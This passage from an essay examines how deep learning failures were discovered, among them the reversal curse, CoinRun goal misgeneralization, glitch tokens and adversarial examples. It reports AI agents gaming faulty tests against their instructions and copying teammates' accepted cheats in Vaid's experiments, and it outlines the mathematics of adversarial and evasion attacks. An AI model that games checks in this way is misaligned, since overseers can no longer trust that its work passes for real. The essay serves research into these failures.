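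Nobody can fully check how celebrities appear in the training data, so the researchers also used invented people. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes how they had GPT-4 make up names and descriptions, then paired these at random to produce sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Some people appeared only with the name first and others only with the description first. After fine-tuning on sentences with the description first, GPT-3 supplied the right name for a description about 97% of the time. When the question reversed the order of the training sentences, it scored close to zero and gave the correct answer no higher probability than a random one.

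The training objective and the data together easily explain this. Training on the sentence about Daphne Barrington makes the description more probable after the name, but does not directly make the name more probable after the description. Anyone who knew that models predict text from left to right, and that most facts appear in only one order in the training data, could have worked this out in advance.

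According to the paper's acknowledgments, however, two of its authors, Mikita Balesni and Asa Cooper Stickland, came across the reversal curse while working on an earlier project. Researchers similarly found emergent misalignment while studying a different question. The reversal curse is therefore better evidence for the skeptic than for the view people usually cite it to support, although the earlier project was hardly undirected probing.

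Hypotheses about training directed later tests. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) tested whether the training objective was responsible for the curse by comparing Llama, which learns to predict the next word, with GLM, which learns to fill gaps using the words on both sides. GLM scored about 80% on a task where Llama scored 0%, and a new fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argued that more data would not solve the problem, because texts mention a few things often and most things rarely, so even the whole internet gives many facts in only one order. They trained models on each text twice, once forward and once reversed with names left intact, and performance on reversal tasks improved greatly.

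All these scores come from 2023 and 2024 models and don't show how current models perform. Even GPT-4 could reverse a fact that appeared in its prompt, so a model that looks facts up can avoid much of the difficulty.

### The wrong goal in a video game

In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued that training might produce a system with its own goal, different from the intended one, and that nobody would see the difference as long as both goals called for the same behavior during training. They based this argument about the learned mechanism on reasoning about the training procedure, since no one had found such a goal inside a network.

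Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed something similar in a simple video game called *CoinRun*. The player starts at the left end of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall, so an agent that had learned to run to the end would have earned the same reward as one that had learned to fetch the coin. Similarly, torn cardboard and yellow light both predicted damage in Maria's parcel photographs.

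The researchers then put the coin elsewhere. The agent still ran skillfully to the end of the level, often missing the coin on the way. This differs from simply performing badly in a new setting, because the agent kept its skills and applied them to the wrong goal. To design the test, someone had to notice that the coin and the end of the level always went together in training, and then separate them.

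A skeptic will object that the researchers set up this failure rather than finding it in a working system. They wanted to show that agents could learn wrong goals, so they chose a game where this was likely to happen. Nobody depended on the agent, and we can't tell from the result how often the problem occurs in products that people use.

That objection is largely right, but it goes too far if it implies that the researchers built the flaw. Shah, Varma and colleagues, who repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), point out that the coin is at the right end of the level in the game's default version. The experimenters changed only the levels used for testing. Ordinary training on the standard game produced the flaw, and scores on that game could not reveal it. The *CoinRun* case is therefore somewhere between a planted flaw and a failure in a product.

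In *CoinRun*, the simple remedy is to vary the coin's position during training. Langosco and colleagues found that agents missed the coin less often when its position varied in more of the training levels. Shah and colleagues found that placing it anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training was enough for an agent to find it anywhere. But applying this remedy requires knowing which two things coincide, which is easy with a coin and a wall but much harder when the training data is a large part of the internet. The fix's success in a small game is therefore weak evidence about modern language models.

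### Cheating that spreads among agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents based on six leading models. Before each experiment, Vaid wrote down the design, the number of agents, the main outcome, the analysis code and the range of results expected under each hypothesis. These records make it unusually clear what Vaid expected. Writing them in advance, a practice called preregistration, prevents researchers from presenting a result as a prediction after the fact.

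The hypothesis drew on knowledge of the training data and objective. Models learn from human writing, which includes much conformity, and later training rewards what people approve of. Social psychologists have long known that people break a rule more readily when they see others break it with approval. An AI agent should therefore be more likely to cheat if a teammate has cheated and the system has accepted the result.

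Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to get around the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish the task. In team experiments, agents could also read a record of their teammates' code, labeled accepted or rejected. In the first experiments, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams, 94% cheated after an accepted cheat appeared in the record, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

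Vaid then tested the explanation by showing agents the same cheat and changing only what was written about it in the record. Adding one line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Across the label experiments, agents were far more likely to copy an accepted cheat than one with a rejection, a reversal or no label, as the hypothesis predicted. But most agents still copied the cheat after the reversal. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the record still cheated. Approval therefore can't fully explain the cheating, and Vaid suggests that the record also contributed by showing agents code that worked.

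The effect didn't appear in every model or on every problem either. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Its training also involved human text and human approval, so these alone don't determine what a model will do. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbor to neighbor on one problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem.

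The objection about built demonstrations applies here too, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only problems with a faulty test. In one experiment, though, 33% of the agents in teams cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. In a follow-up, Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated with that sentence included, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams without it. A company could easily include such a sentence without thinking of it as an invitation to cheat.

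Preregistration shows that a prediction came before a result, but not that it came before anyone knew of the failure. Vaid cites three earlier studies from 2026 in which reward hacking had already passed between agents. The new experiments are good evidence that hypotheses about training can help researchers find out when and why a failure occurs, but they don't show that such a hypothesis first revealed this failure.

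### Explanations that come afterward

The same problem of timing underlies a broader objection, that explaining a failure afterward is not discovering it. Deep learning researchers are good at using the training objective to explain a failure once they know about it. Hallucination, in which a language model confidently states plausible falsehoods, is a good test of this objection because it has an unusually exact explanation.

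Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show that a model's rate of errors depends on how well it can tell true statements from false ones. They divide all plausible statements into valid ones, V, and errors, E, and imagine a quiz. Half of the questions are valid statements drawn from the training data, and half are errors picked at random. The language model takes the quiz indirectly: a statement counts as "valid" if the model would produce it with a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and as "error" otherwise. Their main inequality, in its simplest form, is

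err ≥ 2 × err_quiz − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the chance that the model produces an error when it writes freely, and err_quiz is the share of the quiz that it gets wrong. The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and its training data give to the statements above the threshold. It is small for a model that has learned the overall statistics well.

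The model sometimes writes errors that pass the threshold. It also writes a valid statement too seldom when that statement falls below the threshold, and most of the missing probability goes to errors because there are few valid statements to absorb it.

Suppose a model writes only people's birthdays. One date in 365 is right, so |V|/|E| is 1/364, or about 0.3%. If the model gets 10% of the quiz wrong and δ is 1%, at least 18.7% of the birthdays it writes will be wrong. This calculation assumes the training data contain no mistakes. Kalai and colleagues conclude that the usual training objectives would lead to errors even with perfect data. They add that the analysis doesn't depend on next-word prediction or on a particular architecture.

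The mathematics is sound, but hallucination was already known. Kalai and colleagues say so at the start of their paper, and researchers had described hallucinations in translation and summarization systems years earlier, so the skeptic is right about this example. The theory also uses a narrower idea of truth than most people would expect. *Innovation* (2026), which extends an earlier version of the theory, explains that the earlier version defines a fact as a statement that can occur in the source of the training documents. If the source is Wikipedia, a true statement that is absent from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination.

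The objection doesn't apply to the cipher experiments, because the researchers predicted the results beforehand, including the specific mistakes the models would make. And even a late explanation can help people decide what to test next. Kalai and colleagues also derive that if a fifth of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, a model that has only been trained to predict text should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. A tester who knew this would ask about people who appear once in the training data, while one who knew only that models hallucinate might ask about famous people and be reassured by the results.

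## The view that the difference is one of degree

Emergent misalignment fits the trial-and-surprise view fairly well, and the cipher experiments fit the opposite view. Most of the other cases fit neither, because the researchers knew something about how the system was made and were surprised anyway. A third view holds that this is normal, because few experiments only test a theory or only try things with no idea of what might matter. Philosophers of science have argued about this for decades, mostly with examples from physics and biology.

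### What an observer brings to an observation

In *Patterns of Discovery* (1958), Norwood Russell Hanson called observation "theory-laden", meaning that what people observe depends partly on what they already believe. He asked whether the astronomers Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler would see the same thing at dawn. Tycho, who believed that the sun circled the earth, would see the sun climb above the horizon, while Kepler, who believed that the earth turned, would see the horizon drop away from a stationary sun. Hanson's view contradicts the assumption, once common among philosophers, that scientists could collect neutral observations first and build theories on them afterward.

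Thomas Kuhn gave a historical example in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Between 1690 and 1781, astronomers recorded a star at least seventeen times in places where the planet Uranus must have been. William Herschel then saw through a better telescope that the object looked like a small disk, which was unusual for a star, and he announced a new comet. Astronomers accepted it as a planet only after failing to fit its motion to a comet's orbit.

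In testing, too, one person may dismiss a chatbot's odd answer as noise while another takes it as the first sign of a failure mode, as Betley's team did.

But theory-ladenness is not much of a problem for the skeptic. Every test relies on some "theory", but this can be any prior belief, and it might include no understanding of the network's design. Maria has to know what torn cardboard looks like before she can tell that her network has mislabeled a parcel, but that knowledge includes nothing about the network's architecture, objective, data or learned mechanism.

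### How Dufay found two kinds of electricity

In *Entering New Fields*, the historian of science Steinle (1997) gave the name "exploratory experimentation" to experiments that are not driven by a specific theory. Scientists typically turn to it when they have no theory of a subject, or even lack the concepts to describe it. They vary many conditions in turn and look for stable rules. One of his cases is Charles Dufay, a French naturalist who ran the royal botanical garden in Paris in the 1730s and could draw on its large collections.

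At that time electricity meant what we now call static electricity. If someone rubbed a glass tube, it attracted small objects nearby. Researchers kept lists of which materials behaved this way and which didn't, and Dufay started with those lists. He tested everything he could get hold of. Others had reported that warmth and dryness helped, so he took both to extremes. One material after another moved to the electric list, until he concluded that rubbing would electrify anything a person could rub, except metals.

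Dufay then turned to repulsion. Some researchers had seen electrified objects push others away, but their critics thought other objects nearby were pulling them instead. Dufay rearranged the surroundings until that explanation no longer worked, and even kept a scrap of gold leaf hovering above an electrified tube. He still didn't know when objects would attract and when they would repel, so he varied their size, their material, the distance between them, how strongly he electrified them, and whether he did it by rubbing or by contact. The results were confusing, and for a while he had only one narrow rule: an electrified object attracted an unelectrified one until the second picked up electricity from the first, and then repelled it.

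Dufay found the clue when he brought a third electrified object near the hovering gold leaf. Glass repelled the leaf, but copal, a hard resin, attracted it. He wrote that this disconcerted him enormously. He tried more materials and found that they fell into two groups. In the translation the Victorian historian William Whewell gives, he concluded that "there are two distinct kinds of electricity, very different from one another". He called them vitreous, after glass, and resinous. Each kind repels itself and attracts the other. The narrow rule was a special case of this, because contact gives both objects the same kind.

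Dufay was not testing the hypothesis that there are two electricities, and could hardly have stated it when he started, because researchers took electricity to be a single thing. He knew several theories that invisible streams of matter might cause the effects, but he made little use of them. Still, his experiments were not random, because he knew from earlier reports to try warmth and dryness, and from the dispute over repulsion which alternative explanation to rule out.

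The comparison models in the emergent misalignment study resemble this work. Betley and colleagues had no established theory for predicting which feature of the data mattered, but they had good reasons to vary the code and the user's request rather than, say, the length of the file names.

Richard Burian independently introduced the same term in 1997 to describe the biologist Jean Brachet's research on nucleic acids, which include DNA. Beauchemin and Staley write in *The epistemological significance of exploratory experimentation* that Burian emphasized how Brachet used several techniques to find where and when these substances appeared in the cell, and checked their results against one another. Brachet could therefore locate a substance before knowing what it did. Similarly, testers can identify a failure mode by checking that different kinds of question trigger it, before anyone understands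 the mechanism.

### Theories that direct and theories that inform

Waters's main point in *The Nature and Context of Exploratory Experimentation* (2007) is that exploratory experiments are usually theory-informed even when no theory directs them. In a theory-directed experiment, a theory "generates expectations about what will be observed" (Waters, quoted in Termine, Ratti and Facchini, *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*). In a theory-informed experiment, researchers use background theory to choose instruments and conditions but don't derive an expected result from it. Waters adds that the contrast has several dimensions, some of them continuous, and that one research program can include both kinds of experiment.

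The cipher experiments were theory-directed, because McCoy and colleagues derived the expected result from the training objective. The discovery of emergent misalignment was theory-informed at most, but it also included a small test, in which the team asked the model for a napalm recipe. One would expect a misaligned model to comply, but this one refused, and the team went back to exploring. A single label for the whole discovery would hide this change of method.

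Philosophers also disagree about how much a person can know about a system and still be exploring it. Many have distinguished background theory, which applies to a whole class of systems, from local theory, which describes the parts of one system and how they affect each other. They held that exploratory experiments can use background theory but lack a local theory. Maria's knowledge that image networks often rely on lighting is background theory. Her idea that this network might have learned to rely on the yellow lamps at one depot is at least the beginning of a local theory, so on this account it would have turned her exploring into testing.

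Colaço, in *Rethinking the Role of Theory in Exploratory Experimentation*, argues that this is a mistake, and compares studies of magnetic brain stimulation, in which a coil near the head produces a magnetic pulse that causes a small electric current in the brain. Menkes and colleagues (1999) believed that the left frontal lobe is underactive in depression. They predicted that damping down the right one would restore the balance, and their patients did improve. Levkovitz and colleagues (2009) stimulated deeper tissue in the prefrontal cortex of depressed patients. They had no hypothesis about how the stimulation would change the symptoms, and tried four protocols with different coils and intensities to find out which factors might make the treatment work.

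The first study tested a hypothesis and the second was exploratory, but local theory guided both. Levkovitz and colleagues chose the prefrontal cortex because earlier research had connected it to depression. Colaço concludes that the two kinds of experiment differ in whether the researchers aim to evaluate the local theory or only use it to decide where to look, not in whether local theory is present.

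If Colaço is right, two experiments can draw on the same amount of knowledge and still differ in kind because their aims differ, which fits awkwardly with the idea of a single scale. But the skeptical claim depends less on an experiment's aim than on the knowledge behind it. Maria's tinted photographs would have revealed the same fault whether she was testing a theory about the lamps or just wanted to see what effect color had.

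The philosopher Jutta Schickore has a more basic complaint. She argues that the label "exploratory" has helped historians describe what scientists did but explains little about how such work produces knowledge, or how that differs from testing hypotheses. Beauchemin and Staley start from this complaint and consider a list of criteria for exploratory experiments, for example that no prediction from a prior theory is at stake and that the researchers vary the conditions. They apply the list to searches for new physics at the Large Hadron Collider, only some of which target a specific hypothesis. They argue that the criteria either fail to separate the two kinds of search or fail to show why the difference matters for knowledge. In their view, exploration depends on an experiment's aims and context and on the risks of error the researchers accept, so nobody can recognize it from the procedure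 alone.

In a related criticism, Feest and Devezer (2025) argue that the way researchers on scientific method use the word "exploratory" is too narrow, because it leaves out important kinds of exploration, and too broad, because it doesn't help anyone tell fruitful exploratory data analysis from the harmful kind.

Both criticisms apply to the history of failures. "Exploratory" would describe both Betley's questions to a model whose training data he knew very well and those of someone who types whatever comes to mind into an unfamiliar chatbot. The skeptical claim depends on the difference between those two people, which the label doesn't distinguish.

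### Machine learning as an exploratory field

Computer scientists have argued about what counts as an experiment since long before deep learning succeeded. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote in 1976 that every new machine is an experiment. Four years later Peter Denning objected that researchers need a clear hypothesis, and that building a system to see what happens is not enough. Schiaffonati (2015), in *Stretching the Traditional Notion of Experiment in Computing*, defends a category between these positions. In an "explorative experiment", people investigate what an artifact can do and how it interacts with its surroundings, without a proper theory of it. Since they can't anticipate every outcome, they exercise part of their control only after the artifact is in use.

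That describes how companies release chatbots well, although it predates them. But the main thing the companies lack is a theory of the learned mechanism. They can know the architecture, the objective and the data in detail, whereas Dufay knew nothing comparable about glass and resin.

In *Position*, a 2024 paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Herrmann, Lange and colleagues prefer to think of a continuum from exploratory to confirmatory research, and regard a simple contrast between the two as a simplification. They argue that researchers present most empirical work in the field as confirmatory, meaning that it tests a hypothesis stated in advance, when it is really exploratory. In a typical paper, the team that introduces a new method and shows that it beats older ones also chose the datasets and the measure of success, and knows its own method best. Herrmann and colleagues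 cite a comparison of methods for predicting survival times, in which almost any method could reach almost any rank depending on choices like these. They call for more real tests, such as comparisons by people with no stake in the result, and for more respect for exploration that aims at insight.

Their examples are mostly methods that seemed to work, not failures, but their argument is also a reason for caution when reconstructing the history of failures from published papers. A paper may open with a hypothesis about training and then report the failure it implies, even though the researchers saw the failure first. This would make design understanding look more important to discovery than it was. Herrmann and colleagues count forming hypotheses after the results among the practices that make findings unreliable. Vaid's preregistration guards against this, but few older discoveries have such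 a record. The opposite distortion is also possible, since a careful search may be retold as a lucky accident to make a better story.

A separate debate is about whether scientists can use machine learning as a tool without theory. "Theory" here means knowledge of the subject they are studying, such as biology for a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, rather than knowledge of the network. Andrews (2025) argues in *The Immortal Science of ML* that scientists always rely on theory when they formulate the problem, collect and clean the data, design and train the model, and evaluate it. Those who try to suppress their assumptions are liable to mistake statistical artifacts for discoveries.

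Termine and colleagues accept this for using models but not for building them. The training procedure is the same whatever the data describe, so they think model building mostly doesn't depend on theory of the subject matter. In their view, practitioners could move their methods between sciences without learning much about each one.

If they are right, people can build a system while knowing less than they need to test it well. A contractor who had never seen a parcel depot could have trained Maria's network with a standard architecture and objective, and would have had no particular reason to suspect the lamps.

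### Four choices in a probe

It is easier to say how much knowledge went into a test if we divide the test into parts. Jessica (2022), in *How much should theories guide learning through experiments?*, a post on a statistics blog, does something like this for experiments on people. The researcher chooses which interventions to try, whom to recruit and which aspects of their behavior to study, and hunches about what drives behavior can influence every choice. A probe of a trained network involves four choices:

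1. which system and which behavior to look at
2. which inputs or changes to try
3. what to measure
4. what to recognize as a failure

Maria tested the parcel network because that was her job. She measured the label it gave, and anyone could see that "damaged" was wrong for an intact box. She used her knowledge of the training data only in the second choice, which was to tint the photographs yellow.

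The table applies the same division to five of the cases from the two preceding views. Each entry names the kind of design understanding the researchers relied on. "None" means they relied on habit, ordinary knowledge or earlier results, and a question mark means the coding is uncertain.

| Case | System and behavior | Inputs or changes | Measurement | Recognizing a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
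| Emergent misalignment | Data | None (?) | None | Data (?) |
| Boat-racing agent | None | None | Objective (?) | None |
| Improbable answers to ciphers | Objective | Objective and data | Objective, in part | None |
| The wrong goal in *CoinRun* | Objective (?) | Data | Data (?) | Objective |
| Cheating that spreads among agents | Data and objective (?) | Objective (?) | None | None |

Betley's team studied the insecure-code model because they knew what was in its training file. Their questions came mostly from earlier results on self-description and from trial and error, although knowing that the file was full of bad code may have suggested some of them. Anyone could see that the model's praise for Nazis was bad, but the team could tell that the model had generalized strangely, rather than copied the praise, only because they knew the file contained nothing like it.

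The row for the boat-racing agent is nearly empty because the game was part of an ordinary set of tests, and anyone can see that a boat on fire and going in circles is not winning the race. Knowledge of the objective probably entered only through the score, which was both the training reward and the measure of success. People who know what a system was rewarded for can be misled if they measure only that.

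In the cipher experiments, McCoy and colleagues used the training objective to choose the tasks and the improbable sentences, and rough knowledge of the training data to choose rare ciphers. They mostly measured accuracy, as any tester would. They also checked whether the wrong answers were more probable than the right ones, which only someone with their hypothesis would have thought to do.

In *CoinRun*, knowledge of the training levels suggested moving the coin, and probably also suggested recording separately whether the agent reached the coin and whether it reached the end. Knowing the objective mattered most for the last choice. Someone who didn't know that the reward was for the coin would have watched the agent run skillfully to the end of the level and seen nothing wrong. The first entry is uncertain because the researchers drew on a general argument about what training might produce,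 which was speculation about learned mechanisms rather than knowledge of one.

Vaid's hypothesis drew on both the data and the objective, but earlier studies of cheating among agents might have been enough reason to choose this behavior. Social psychology alone could also have supplied the labels that marked a cheat as accepted or rejected.

Actual knowledge of a learned mechanism appears nowhere in the table, and neither does knowledge of the architecture. Knowledge of the data and the objective appears mostly in the first two columns, which cover how people decided where to look. The table has only five cases, chosen because their histories are unusually well documented, so this pattern is only suggestive. But it may explain why the two sides describe the same discoveries so differently. The skeptic tends to describe the moment when someone noticed an odd output, which usually took only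 ordinary knowledge, while the other side tends to describe how the researchers came to be looking at that output.

### Whether the view says anything

The main objection to this view is that it is empty. If background knowledge enters every probe, saying that it entered a particular one adds nothing. Even a person who sends random characters to a chatbot has chosen an alphabet and decided to read the replies. No discovery could count against the view, so we can't use it to explain how people found deep learning's failures or to judge whether losing understanding would matter.

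The objection is right about the bare statement that all testing involves some theory, but it doesn't apply to claims about how much knowledge went into a test, which choice it informed, and whether it was general or specific to the system, because those claims can be false. For example, if a historian found that the boat-racing researchers had picked the game because its scoring rule looked exploitable, the first entry in that row would have to change.

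The difference between specific and general knowledge is especially useful because it doesn't match the division between the two opposing views. McCoy and colleagues needed only general knowledge, and nothing that only OpenAI knew. Every model of GPT-4's kind had learned to predict text, and the researchers estimated from public web text which tasks were rare. Betley's team, who made the best example of an accidental discovery, relied on specific knowledge of 6,000 training examples that they had filtered themselves.

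This general knowledge is in papers and textbooks, so it would survive even if nobody could explain how a particular new model came about. Knowledge of how a particular model was made is easier to lose. If an AI system assembles the training data and no person reads it, nobody will know the data as Betley's team knew theirs, unless the system keeps good records and someone consults them. A skeptic may be right that most testers get by on general knowledge but still underestimate the harm of losing this specific knowledge.

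Andrews raises a different difficulty. Inductive inference, which draws general conclusions from observed cases, always requires both theory and evidence, and Andrews denies that it can move along a sliding scale between them. On this account, neither contribution is a quantity, so the question "how much knowledge entered" would have no answer.

That may be true of inference as a whole, but the question about probes is narrower. Suppose the delivery company hires two testers with similar experience, Maria and Tom, and gives the depot notes only to Maria. If testers with the notes, like Maria, find the yellow-light fault far more often than testers without them, like Tom, then the notes helped, and we can tell this without measuring all the theory Maria knows. The comparison measures how much one piece of knowledge helps testers find one fault, given whatever else they know.

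This view doesn't give a single number for how much understanding guided a discovery, because understanding can inform some choices in a search and not others. The word "degree" is misleading if it suggests such a number.

The answer can also change over time. After Maria reports the fault, the company might add yellow tints to the checklist it uses for every image network. Tom then runs the checklist on a new network, knowing nothing about its training data, and finds a similar fault. His probing is undirected, but the tints are on the list only because Maria read the notes. The skeptic can say that Tom no longer needs the notes, which is true for faults that involve yellow light. It is much less clear whether the checklist would help with a fault that nobody has yet understood.

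## Would undirected testing have found the same failures?

Tom's checklist finds yellow-light faults because Maria once read the depot notes. The causal premise of the skeptical claim concerns what would have happened if nobody had read them. Tom might still have found the fault by trying things at random, and the three views disagree about how much later. If people find failures through trial and surprise, the delay should be short. If finding them depends on hypotheses, the delay should be long, or Tom should never find the fault. If the difference is one of degree, the delay should vary a lot from one failure to another. Nobody can rerun the history, but for some failures we can estimate how long a random search would have taken.

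### How long a random search takes

The estimate depends on the hit rate, p, which is the share of probes of a given kind that reveal the failure. If the probes are independent and all have the same chance of success, a tester needs 1/p of them on average. The chance of finding the failure within n probes is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

because (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that all n of them miss.

Suppose Tom has 400 ways to alter a photograph and picks one at random each time. Only two of them add enough yellow to expose the fault, so each probe has a 0.5% chance of finding it, and he needs 200 probes on average. His chance of finding the fault is 39% within 100 probes and 63% within 200. Maria has read about the lamps and the camera angles and mostly tries those. If a quarter of her probes expose the fault, she needs four on average.

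Knowledge that raises the hit rate from p to q is worth log₂(q/p) bits, where each bit halves the average length of the search. Maria's hit rate is 50 times Tom's, so the notes are worth about 5.6 bits in this search. In a search for a fault unrelated to lighting or angles, the notes might distract her and so have negative value.

The formula fits a tester who works at random better than one who works by habit. If Tom always runs the same checklist and it includes no color changes, his hit rate for this fault is zero, no matter how many times he runs it.

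### Glitch tokens

Language models read text as tokens rather than letters. Tokens are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and a separate program called a tokenizer cuts the text into them. The network then looks up a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding. GPT-2 and GPT-3 shared a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and a few of these made the models behave very oddly. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, reported that when they asked ChatGPT to repeat the token " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". A version of GPT-3 responded to similar requests with evasions, insults and strange jokes.

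Rumbelow and Watkins were developing a way to generate prompts that lead a model to a chosen output, not looking for failures. Their method depends on tokens with related meanings having similar embeddings. To examine this, they clustered the embeddings and looked up the token nearest the center of each cluster. The same few peculiar strings kept appearing, unrelated to the clusters. The researchers guessed wrongly that these tokens had the embeddings closest to zero, then found that many were unusually close to the average of all 50,257 embeddings. Web searches for the strings turned up little, so they asked ChatGPT, which gave a bewildering answer.

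The probable cause is a mismatch between the web text used to build the tokenizer's vocabulary and the more carefully filtered text used to train the model. Commenters on *SolidGoldMagikarp* traced several of the strings to a Reddit forum where people count upward together, one number per post. The most active members' usernames appeared often enough to become tokens, but the filtering probably removed their posts, so the model hardly ever saw those tokens in training.

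In the five cases in the table of choices, nobody used knowledge of what was inside the network. With glitch tokens, white-box access to the embeddings of open models led directly to the failure. But a random search would also have found glitch tokens very quickly, which weakens the case they make for understanding a network, or at least for looking inside it.

Rumbelow and Watkins asked a GPT-3 model to repeat every token in the vocabulary, set aside those it repeated properly, and gave the remaining few thousand to ChatGPT in lists of 50. ChatGPT failed on 374. They classed about 241 of these as merely confused, such as "bsite", which ChatGPT repeated as "website", and about 133 as truly weird. The truly weird tokens were about 0.26% of the 50,257 in the vocabulary, so a tester who picked tokens at random would need about 380 tries on average to find one, and would have a 93% chance of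 finding one within 1,000. At one request per second, the average search would take a little over six minutes. After the post appeared, one reader wrote a script that sent tokens to another GPT-3 model one at a time, and it found "herical", which was not in the original cluster.

The skeptic can reasonably count this calculation as support, but it assumes that the tester draws tokens from the vocabulary and asks the model to repeat them. This requires knowing that the model works with tokens and where to find the list, which is very basic knowledge of the architecture. A tester who types ordinary sentences would find far fewer glitch tokens, since they cause trouble precisely because they rarely occur in ordinary text. If one message in ten million contained a glitch token, a single tester would be unlikely to find one, but a chatbot that receives a hundred million messages a day would still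 get about ten such messages daily.

*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) used the explanation to build a detection method. It takes candidate tokens from the tokenizer and ranks them by their embeddings. The ranking works because training affects rare tokens differently from common ones. If a token never appears in the training text, the network gets no signal for adjusting that token's input embedding, but it is constantly trained not to produce the token. Such tokens end up with similar, recognizable embeddings. Land and Bartolo then prompt the model to repeat the candidates to confirm which ones it can't handle.

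For the open model OLMo, the check confirmed 191 of 49,575 tokens as under-trained, or 0.39%. Among the 993 tokens in the top 2% of the ranking, it confirmed 175, or 17.6%. Knowledge of the tokenizer and embeddings therefore raised the hit rate about 46-fold and cut the average search for a first hit from about 260 tokens to about six.

At one token per second, that saves about four minutes. The method is more useful to someone who wants nearly all the bad tokens, because the 993 candidates include 92% of them. A random search would have to cover about 45,000 tokens to find as many, which would take over 12 hours instead of 17 minutes. But 12 hours of computer time is cheap, and the vocabulary is small enough to test completely. Anyone who thought of testing the whole list would have found glitch tokens without any of this knowledge.

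### Why random noise misses adversarial examples

There are far too many possible images to test them all. Christian Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in a late 2013 paper that compared computed changes to handwritten digits with random ones. For each digit, they computed the smallest change that would make a network mislabel it. The network mislabeled every altered digit, though a person could still read them easily. Random noise about 16 times as strong made the digits hard for people to read, yet the network still labeled 51% of them correctly.

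A simplified classifier shows why. Suppose it multiplies each of an image's n pixel values by a weight, adds up the results, and chooses a label according to whether the total is above or below zero. If we change the pixels by amounts η₁ to ηₙ, the total shifts by

w₁η₁ + w₂η₂ + … + wₙηₙ

Suppose also that no pixel may change by more than a small amount ε. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) points out that the most damaging change moves every pixel by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. All the terms then have the same sign, and the total shifts by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. If each pixel instead moves up or down by ε at random, most of the terms cancel. The shift is zero on average, and its typical size is only about εm√n if the weights are similar in size.

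The computed change is therefore √n times as strong as a typical random one. A 28 by 28 pixel image of a handwritten digit has 784 values, so the factor is 28. A 224 by 224 pixel color photograph has 150,528 values, so the factor is about 388.

If a tenth of the largest possible shift is enough to change the label of a digit, about one random pattern in 400 will do it, and a random search will be as quick as it was for glitch tokens. If half the largest shift is necessary, fewer than one pattern in 10⁴² will work, and knowing the signs of the weights is worth at least 141 bits. For the photograph, fewer than one random pattern in 10³⁰⁰ produces even a tenth of the largest shift, which is too few for any number of testers or users to find by chance.

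Real networks are not this simple, but an experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues supports the same conclusion. If random noise often produced damaging patterns, a network trained on noisy images should learn to resist them. An ordinary network mislabeled 89.4% of their adversarial digits. A network trained with every pixel randomly moved up or down by the full ε still mislabeled 86.2%, while one trained on computed adversarial examples mislabeled 17.9%.

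### Two routes to the same discovery

Two groups working on different problems found these computed changes independently. In a public interview with the company Scale AI, Szegedy said that he discovered adversarial examples in 2011 but was too lazy to publish them for almost two years. A colleague then suggested a joint paper on curious properties of neural networks, and adversarial examples became its main subject as other contributors dropped out. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, gives a 2012 e-mail as his own earliest written record of the work.

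Szegedy's group was trying to interpret what networks had learned, according to *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), which cites a talk by Goodfellow, a co-author of the 2013 paper. The researchers looked for the smallest change to an image that would turn one label into another. They expected the background or the object's shape to change, which would have shown what the network relied on, but the changes were almost invisible. Their hypothesis that networks rely on features people can see was wrong, but it gave them a reason to run the search that revealed the failure.

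Battista Biggio's group came from computer security, where researchers assume that somebody will try to defeat the system. Spammers, for example, misspell suspicious words and add innocent ones until a filter lets the message through. By 2004, researchers had shown that changing a few well-chosen words could beat linear spam filters, which add up a weight for each word.

Some researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers, whose calculations are more complicated, would be safer. Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov built linear and nonlinear detectors for malicious PDF files and attacked both. Their attack succeeded on 50% of malicious files against the linear detector but only 0.025% against the nonlinear one, according to a later talk also titled *Wild Patterns* (Biggio, 2025). Šrndić and Laskov concluded that the nonlinearity must be protecting the detector.

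Biggio and Roli recall asking themselves what would happen if somebody designed the attack for nonlinear classifiers. The result was Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, with Šrndić and Laskov among the co-authors. They first specified the adversary's goal, what the adversary knows, and which changes the adversary can make. They then wrote the attack as an optimization problem:

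minimize g(x), subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max

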